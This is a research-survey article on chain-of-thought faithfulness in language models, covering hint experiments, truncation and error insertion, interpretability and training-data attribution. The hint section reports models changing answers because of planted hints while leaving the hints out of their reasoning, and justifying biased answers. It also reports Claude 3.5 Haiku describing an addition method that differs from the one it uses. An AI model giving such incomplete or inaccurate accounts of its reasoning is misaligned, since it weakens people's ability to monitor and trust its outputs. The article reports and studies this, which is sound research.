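| ARC Easy (school science) | 96%, 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are averages over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake. On ARC Easy, the model's answer was almost always settled before it wrote anything. On LogiQA, the reasoning steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning hardly makes it more accurate.

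Replacing the written steps with dots did not raise accuracy above answering with no steps at all, which suggests that the steps do more than give the model extra tokens to compute with. Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from their meaning and not from a code hidden in the phrasing.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a question and record its answer, say B. They then ask it again with a hint that points to C. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model switches in 50 cases and mentions the hint in 20 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 40%.

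Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put the correct option in the same position in every example question in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern but justified whichever option the model had picked.

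In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

These rates vary widely between reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answer miss most of these mentions.

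The rates also depend on how mentions are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the hint giving a professor's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Lie to Me*, this hint has one of the lowest acknowledgement rates, at 53.9%, but in Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 open-weight models, it is the most openly acknowledged. Models mention it in both the chain of thought and the answer in 58.8% of the affected cases.

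A chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. A hint can affect the answer directly or through what the model writes. If a professor's opinion leads a model to check option C first, and the model then chooses C because of the check, the text may correctly describe the check without mentioning the professor. To test for such cases, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes replacing each chain that doesn't mention the hint with three dots, while keeping the hint in the question. If the model no longer gives the hinted answer, the hint's effect depended on the text.

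A model may also leave a hint unmentioned because it agrees with the model's own working. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Where the answer settles

Lanham and colleagues cut chains of about four sentences, but a reasoning model may write hundreds. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut these long chains after every sentence, closed the reasoning, forced the model to answer and recorded the probability of its most likely answer. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise in this probability the commitment boundary. For example, if the probability is 0.20 before the first sentence and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.93 after each of the first four, the third sentence is the boundary.

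The experiment covered three open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, excluding problems that a model could solve without writing anything. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the most influential sentence typically raised the probability 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was doubts and checks that left the answer unchanged.

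Scalena and colleagues also made small changes to numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of cases. When they kept the whole text and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. Altering half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%. The later text therefore had some influence, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers even with the earlier reasoning intact.

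The boundary may often be just the sentence where the answer first appears. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave one model's partial chains of thought to a second model. On AIME problems, when the second model had to answer immediately, it usually became correct only once the text contained the answer (94.5% of cases). When it could continue reasoning first, it usually became correct before that point (88.1%). Forcing an immediate answer therefore measures what the model can extract from the text so far, and can miss progress towards a solution.

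The text after the boundary also looks redundant only in hindsight. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but that outcome isn't certain until the check is done. In a good proportion of chains, gpt-oss-20b was confident in one answer and later switched to another.

Skipping the checks saves tokens but can lower accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise from the model's internal activity when it had settled on an answer, and stopped the reasoning there. On mathematics problems, this saved up to 55% of the tokens, with the largest saving for Gemma 4. They call the loss of accuracy negligible, but for gpt-oss-20b it depended on how soon they stopped the reasoning. Stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 80% to about 71%. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept accuracy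 at about 78%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens.

### Inserting an error

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. Then they put a mistake into that beginning and asked again, using 100 problems for each type of mistake.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a calculation error |
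|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

Other changes did much less damage. Switching units partway through lowered scores by an average of 9 points, though some questions didn't specify the unit of the answer. Leaving out steps lowered scores by about 2 points, and adding irrelevant ones had almost no effect.

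The beginnings came from the benchmark's own solutions, so a model that copied an error was relying on someone else's work. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited each model's own text instead. They used nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 600 competition problems that all the models had solved. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes at each cut. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then had the model continue eight times and counted it as robust if at least five continuations were correct.

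The models almost always recovered from changes to their reasoning, though the smallest did so least reliably. Early changes did more harm than late ones. When a false rule about multiplying by 9 appeared in its reasoning, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the problem.

Rewording the model's reasoning so far did the most consistent harm, although a manual check of 100 cases found that the meaning was preserved. About 15% of sentences in these chains normally express doubt about what came before. The reworded text had fewer than half as many, and the models continued in this more confident style, often finishing much sooner. Lanham and colleagues had found no such harm from rewording in 2023. A likely reason for the difference is that reasoning models rely on doubting and checking their work, and the older model's four-sentence chains left little room for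 either.

Reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters did well in this experiment, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in *Fragile Thoughts*. We can't attribute the whole difference to the reasoning models' training, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models had already solved and gave them much more opportunity to recover.

### Ignoring an error or repairing it

If a model reaches the right answer despite an error inserted into its chain of thought, it may have relied on the text but noticed and corrected the error, or it may not have used the text at all. We can't tell which from the final answer alone.

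*Fragile Thoughts* includes examples of three reactions to arithmetic errors in the chain of thought. GPT-4o mini was told that Mark had 42 + 14 = 54 buttons, halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash was given a solution that said 40 − 7 = 89, called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large was given the same solution as Gemini and said it would correct any mistakes. It also used 33, but never said which number had been wrong. A search for words such as "typo" would miss this last kind of repair.

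Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to count these reactions in more than 21,000 continuations, mostly using a language model as the judge. It was easy to tell whether an error had led to a wrong answer. Among the remaining continuations, the share that the judge labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how its instructions defined ignoring and correcting. Two people classified 500 continuations using fixed definitions and agreed on 97.4% of them. They found that many continuations the original judge had labeled as corrections had ignored the error.

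A second edit can settle some cases without anyone interpreting the text. The experimenter removes all the reasoning, makes the model answer immediately, and compares the result with what happened after the inserted error.

| | The inserted error changes the answer | The answer survives the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer without any reasoning** | The model followed the text although it didn't need it | The model may have ignored the error or repaired it |
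| **Wrong answer without any reasoning** | The model needed the text and followed the error | The model repaired the step or worked it out again |

Only the top right cell remains ambiguous, so for those cases researchers have to look at what the model wrote next. Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences, which suggests that the models reacted to it. QwQ-32B's chains also grew by 16% after a wrong step and by 167% after the Wikipedia text, which is another sign of a reaction.

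Von Recum and colleagues tested whether doubt causes recovery or only accompanies it by adding the word "Wait" after each insertion on a set of logic problems. This raised the models' recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the insertion was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, placed early in their reasoning. It raised the rate by only about 1 point when the insertion was a wrong step, perhaps because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

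A stricter test requires the model to explain any change of conclusion. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and law. They counted a response as faithful only if it met two conditions. First, the reasoning and the answer had to support the same conclusion, unless the model identified a reason for departing from it. Second, the inserted argument had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the first condition.

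However, if the second condition is read literally, a model fails it by openly rejecting the inserted argument and returning to its original conclusion. We would want a careful reasoner to do this, so failing this condition alone is weak evidence that the model disregards its text.

Even when a model visibly repairs its chain of thought, the text may leave out some of what the model computed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that a model's text doesn't always mention the internal concepts that drive its answer.

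### Tasks that need the steps

Models depend more on their written reasoning when they would struggle to answer without it. Lanham and colleagues found that writing out steps for addition problems changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add. At any given difficulty, larger models depended on the steps less. Similarly, on seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, writing out steps changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

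Jia and Mu found the same pattern when they inserted errors into reasoning that had led to a right answer. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer more often on tests where its accuracy was lower. It did so in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school word problems (86.5% accuracy), 22.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (74.8% accuracy), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks (57.9% accuracy).

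The inserted errors also differed in type. Those in GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations, and those in the other tasks were misleading statements. To separate the effects of difficulty and error type, Jia and Mu put misleading statements into GSM8K solutions, which led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time. They also put wrong numbers into a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. These led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading statements in the same task had done so in less than a quarter of cases. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal, but so can the type of error.

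On a hard task, a model gets some answers right by luck, so it would sometimes go wrong even when continuing from its own unedited text. Luck doesn't fully explain the effect of inserting an error, because the continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted words than the continuations that ignored the error.

A model can also need its reasoning steps when a task contains conflicting information. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single clear opinion and others that mixed praise and criticism. Deleting a sentence of reasoning changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time for the clear reviews and 35% of the time for the mixed ones. The rates were 8% and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 18% and 30% for GPT-OSS-120B.

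These results suggest that a chain of thought explains a model's answer better when the model needs the steps to reach it. If the model can easily manage without them, the steps may have little to do with its answer. A model that needs the steps is also more likely to answer wrongly when they contain a mistake. How difficult a task is depends on the model, so a stronger model may not rely on the steps in a task where a weaker one did.

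### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt includes an irrelevant remark about the probability that the apple is of a certain variety. Such details distracted Claude models more as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted but too readily treated a problem as a familiar one. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning hurts, so their results don't show how common such tasks are.

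To settle that question, researchers have to vary the length of the chain on the same problems. In ordinary use, models write more about hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so comparing long and short answers would confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty. Young cites work by Yuyang Wu and colleagues that found accuracy rises as chains get longer and then falls.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even without distractions. Suppose a model divides a task into k steps. Smaller steps are easier, so let the chance of an error from the difficulty of each step be 1/k², and add a fixed 0.25% chance of a slip. If any error ruins the answer, then

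accuracy = (1 − 1/k² − 0.0025)^k

This gives 80% for 5 steps, 90% for 20 and 81% for 80. Each step is too hard when there are few of them, and mistakes add up when there are many. A model that checks its work can recover from some mistakes, so its best number of steps is higher.

The best length for a chain of thought also varies between problems for the same model. This is why Qwen3-32B did better on altered AIME problems but worse on the originals when Jang and colleagues stopped its reasoning early.

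## Evidence from inside the model and from its training data

Editing a chain of thought changes only the text a model reads. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also change the numbers it computes while processing that text, and those who control its training can change the data it learns from. Both kinds of experiment can show what causes an answer, but so far they have done so mostly for short questions or in small models.

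### Replacing activations

An activation is the output of one component of the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer, at one position in the text. To find out which activations an answer depends on, researchers replace them with activations from a different input, a method called activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on sums such as "226 − 68 =":

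1. They ran the model on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations.
2. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with the saved one.
3. They measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose.
4. They repeated this for each component and position, and averaged over many sums.

If replacing a component's activation doesn't change the output, the model may not use that component, or another component may carry the same information. Similarly, two sentences in a chain of thought may state the same result.

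Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads mattered. These heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network raise the score of the right answer. To check that this circuit was nearly complete, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over many sums. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the intact model gets 1 and a model with all its activations averaged gets 0. They used only sums that the model got right, so the circuit explains the model's correct answers better than its mistakes.

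A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read information from the activations. Probes could read the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards. But a probe shows only that information is present, so researchers also need interventions to test whether the model uses it.

### A middle step that can be swapped

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a network usually respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. They traced how features affected one another on a given prompt, then tested these effects by suppressing or activating features in the original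 model.

One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for Dallas | The Texas features weaken, and the model names another state's capital |
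| Suppress the features for "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, but those for Texas hardly change |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Their effect is strong evidence for a middle step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it used both an inference and a shortcut to answer this question.

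Such shortcuts make it hard to measure two-step inference from answers alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together in text. The researchers excluded questions where the subject and the answer might have appeared together in training.

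Fine-tuning (further training) on invented facts rules out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained this way, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A model's ability to make a two-step inference therefore depends partly on how it learned the facts.

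Newer models can take more reasoning steps without writing them out. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

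Meaningless extra text improved these scores. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60%. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from adding dots. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

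### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, it used two routes at once:

- A rough route combined "near 36" with "near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- An exact route combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concluded that the sum ended in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. When the model was asked how it got this, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. People usually describe addition this way, and the model probably learned the description from them. It separately learned the method it uses to add.

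The model also uses the exact route for problems that are not written as sums. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain why the same feature helps to date a journal.

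These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model did. The readable network is an imperfect copy of the model. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. The interventions on the original model show that particular features affect particular answers, but not how often the model works the same way on other prompts.

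### Heuristics and algorithms

Nikankin and colleagues described a less sophisticated way of doing arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for the task. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

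Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. Several rules support each answer, so removing one often doesn't change it. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

A set of partial rules can still be an exact algorithm. A computer can subtract 68 from 226 using only remainders:

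| Divide by | Remainder of 226 | Remainder of 68 | Remainder of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

(In the first row, 2 − 5 is −3, and adding 7 gives 4.) The only whole number from 0 to 1,000 with the remainders 4, 4 and 2 is 158. The three rows together always determine the answer, though no single row does. Claude's method for 36 + 59 could be exact too. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough route only has to come within five of the true sum. If it missed by more, we would expect answers such as 85 or 105, with the right last digit.

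I think we should call a set of rules an algorithm if together they give the right answer for every input in a stated range. The rules in Llama 3 8B don't meet this standard, because many neurons are inactive on sums that their rule should cover. When the model made a mistake, more of these neurons were relevant on average than when it was right, but they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The difference was small, so we can't yet use this account to predict very well which sums the model will get wrong.

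The heuristics may also be more organised than a "bag" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in the same model. A neuron that responds to even results belonged to the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. The heuristics might therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit method, although this comparison covered only a small sample of neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that its methods can't rule out that a model uses exact computation alongside heuristics.

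*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly followed the same rules whether an arithmetic problem was written in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. But *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic had little in common with circuits for language in five models. An explanation of how a model adds may therefore not explain how it follows an argument.

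### Looking inside longer reasoning

These experiments mostly explain how a model chooses a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to the written steps of Qwen3. It first estimates which steps' internal activations most affect the score of the answer, then sets those activations to zero and lets the model continue. Because zeroing almost any activation can disrupt a model, it compares the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the activations of other steps at matched positions.

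*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) transfers activations from a run with written steps into a run without them, to see whether the second run becomes more like the first. This can test whether the steps have their effect through those activations. However, the study uses ordinary models prompted to write steps, not reasoning models.

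Researchers at Anthropic are also developing ways to read a model's unwritten intermediate results. Their "Jacobian lens" translates activations from the middle layers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version finds these intermediate results more reliably, but they ask readers to treat this finding as preliminary. As with a probe, researchers still have to change the activation to test whether the answer depends on it.

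Researchers are far from a complete account of how a reasoning model works internally. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to ask which training documents led a model to give an answer. The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers. Repeating this for millions of documents is impossible in practice, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. These calculate what would happen if one document counted very slightly more or less in training:

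influence of document x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each model parameter. H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change, which determines how far they would move if one document were given slightly more weight in training.

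A small example shows how the approximation works. Suppose a model consists of one number, the average of its training data 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. The influence function predicts that removing the 9 would lower the average to 3.67, but the new average is actually 3. The estimate is off because it assumes a small change, and the 9 is a third of the data. With a million numbers it would be almost exact, but a language model adds other sources of error. One is that researchers have to approximate H, because it would have billions of rows and columns.

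In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were easy mathematics. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered the whole response.

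| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Times a reasoning answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with a formula or program for slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. Documents that influenced the answer to one factual question mostly did not influence the answers to others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, rather than retrieving the answers.

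The absence of answers among the top documents is weaker evidence than it looks. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the sample did contain those answers. But if thousands of documents contain "3 × 7 = 21", removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would have a low influence even if the model had memorised the product. This problem affects common arithmetic facts far more than a fact like the year a particular library opened, which was one of the factual questions.

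Memorised answers don't easily explain why the same documents influenced the model's answers to similar questions. Similar wording doesn't fully explain it either, since the shared influence mostly disappeared for control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning. Some of this shared influence seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

The sample covers only a small part of the training data, so rare documents outside it might have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also left out the later fine-tuning data and measured influence only through the feed-forward layers. Neither model was a reasoning model, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning adds.

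Later work gives more reasons to be cautious about influence estimates. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may score highly because of a feature that merely correlates with the one being studied. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. But when Ruis and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, removing the documents rated most influential hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Such checks take a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies grammar, retraining models to check the estimates took about 5,700 GPU hours.

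### Training a model on known data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what data it has been trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an artificial dataset from short strings of letters and two operations. Operation A moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Operation B moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate result.

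| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA | BB | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB, BA, BB | AA | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB | BA | 0% | 100% |

The models were always right on pairs they had seen in training. In the last row, they wrote the steps for the familiar pair but still reached the right answer, because A and B give the same result in either order. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make the length four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of examples a model has learned from.

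The experiment gives the models little reason to learn that operations combine freely. Applying A twice restores the original string, because the alphabet has 26 letters, and AB has the same result as BA. The three pairs in the first row therefore produce only two different results, and BB produces one that never appeared. Zhao and colleagues also tried other operations, but an ordinary language model sees far more combinations in training. The failure was also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned a new pair that made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

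Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's expected error on new data can exceed its training error by at most an amount that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that error must rise with that distance. When no test example could have appeared in training, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so it doesn't rule out any result.

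Other controlled experiments have found more generalisation. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on questions about fictional worlds improved existing models' answers to real questions that required combining several facts. The fictional worlds contained none of those facts, so the models must have improved at combining facts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when the tasks were slightly harder than those in its earlier training, with pass@128 rising by 42% in the best case. Generalisation therefore depends on both the kind of training and how far the tasks are from the training data.

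### A puzzle that is too easy

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model trained on a million random boards, each followed by a teaching program's list of moves. It solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorised the solutions.

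But the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved. Given a board that was already solved, it made a few moves and then tried an impossible move. It gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97%, so it was not simply unsure. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training data probably contained no easy starting boards.

The training data did, however, include nearly solved positions, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. None of the training solutions started from one. The right move depends only on the current position of the tiles, but the model's choice also depended on how the game had reached that position. Its excellent score on random boards did not reveal this dependence, because random boards almost never start close to the solution.

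This clearly shows how a model can solve hard problems and fail easy ones, but it doesn't show that large language models fail for the same reason. Bhatia's model learned one task from one kind of example, whereas a large model's training is far more varied. To test this explanation on a large model, researchers would need to know which easy cases are missing from its training data.

### Facts learned in one direction

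A model's answers can also depend on the order in which its training data presented a fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but when given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training data put the name first, the model produced the right description from the name 50% of the time and never produced the right name from the description. In the latter case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

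The failure affects facts stored in the weights, since models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. Next-token training explains some of the difference, because it teaches a model to predict the end of a sentence from its beginning, not the beginning from the end.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33%. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and because the reverse questions covered only parents that the model had already named.

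Models trained in the ordinary way still show the reversal curse, but changes to the training data can reduce or prevent it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also trained models on reversed text, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the curse by adding a different kind of example to the training data.

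Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities rose from near zero to 45%. Accuracy stayed at zero if the training never required the model to predict the first item in the fact, such as the celebrity's name.

Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. Its activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier given the difference between two activations could not tell whether they came from such a pair or from two unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection might still exist. If the two directions are separate, a model corrected on a false fact in one direction could still give the old answer when asked in the other.

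## Profiles of ability and failure across many tasks

Each experiment so far locates a limit on one kind of problem, such as adding numbers or moving disks. To describe a model across many tasks, we need a common measure for comparing how hard a legal question and a chess problem are for it, and in what respect. Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) built such a measure by rating the demands of each question.

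### Rating what a question demands

They wrote 18 rubrics. Each describes six levels of one demand that a question can make, from 0 (none) to 5 or above, and gives three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, with levels running roughly from primary school (1) to postgraduate study (5). A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

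The last two rubrics cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the Internet. Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer. A question with ten easy sums has a higher volume than a question with one, but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning. A separate percentage, unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

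GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. The five people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

### From success rates to an ability

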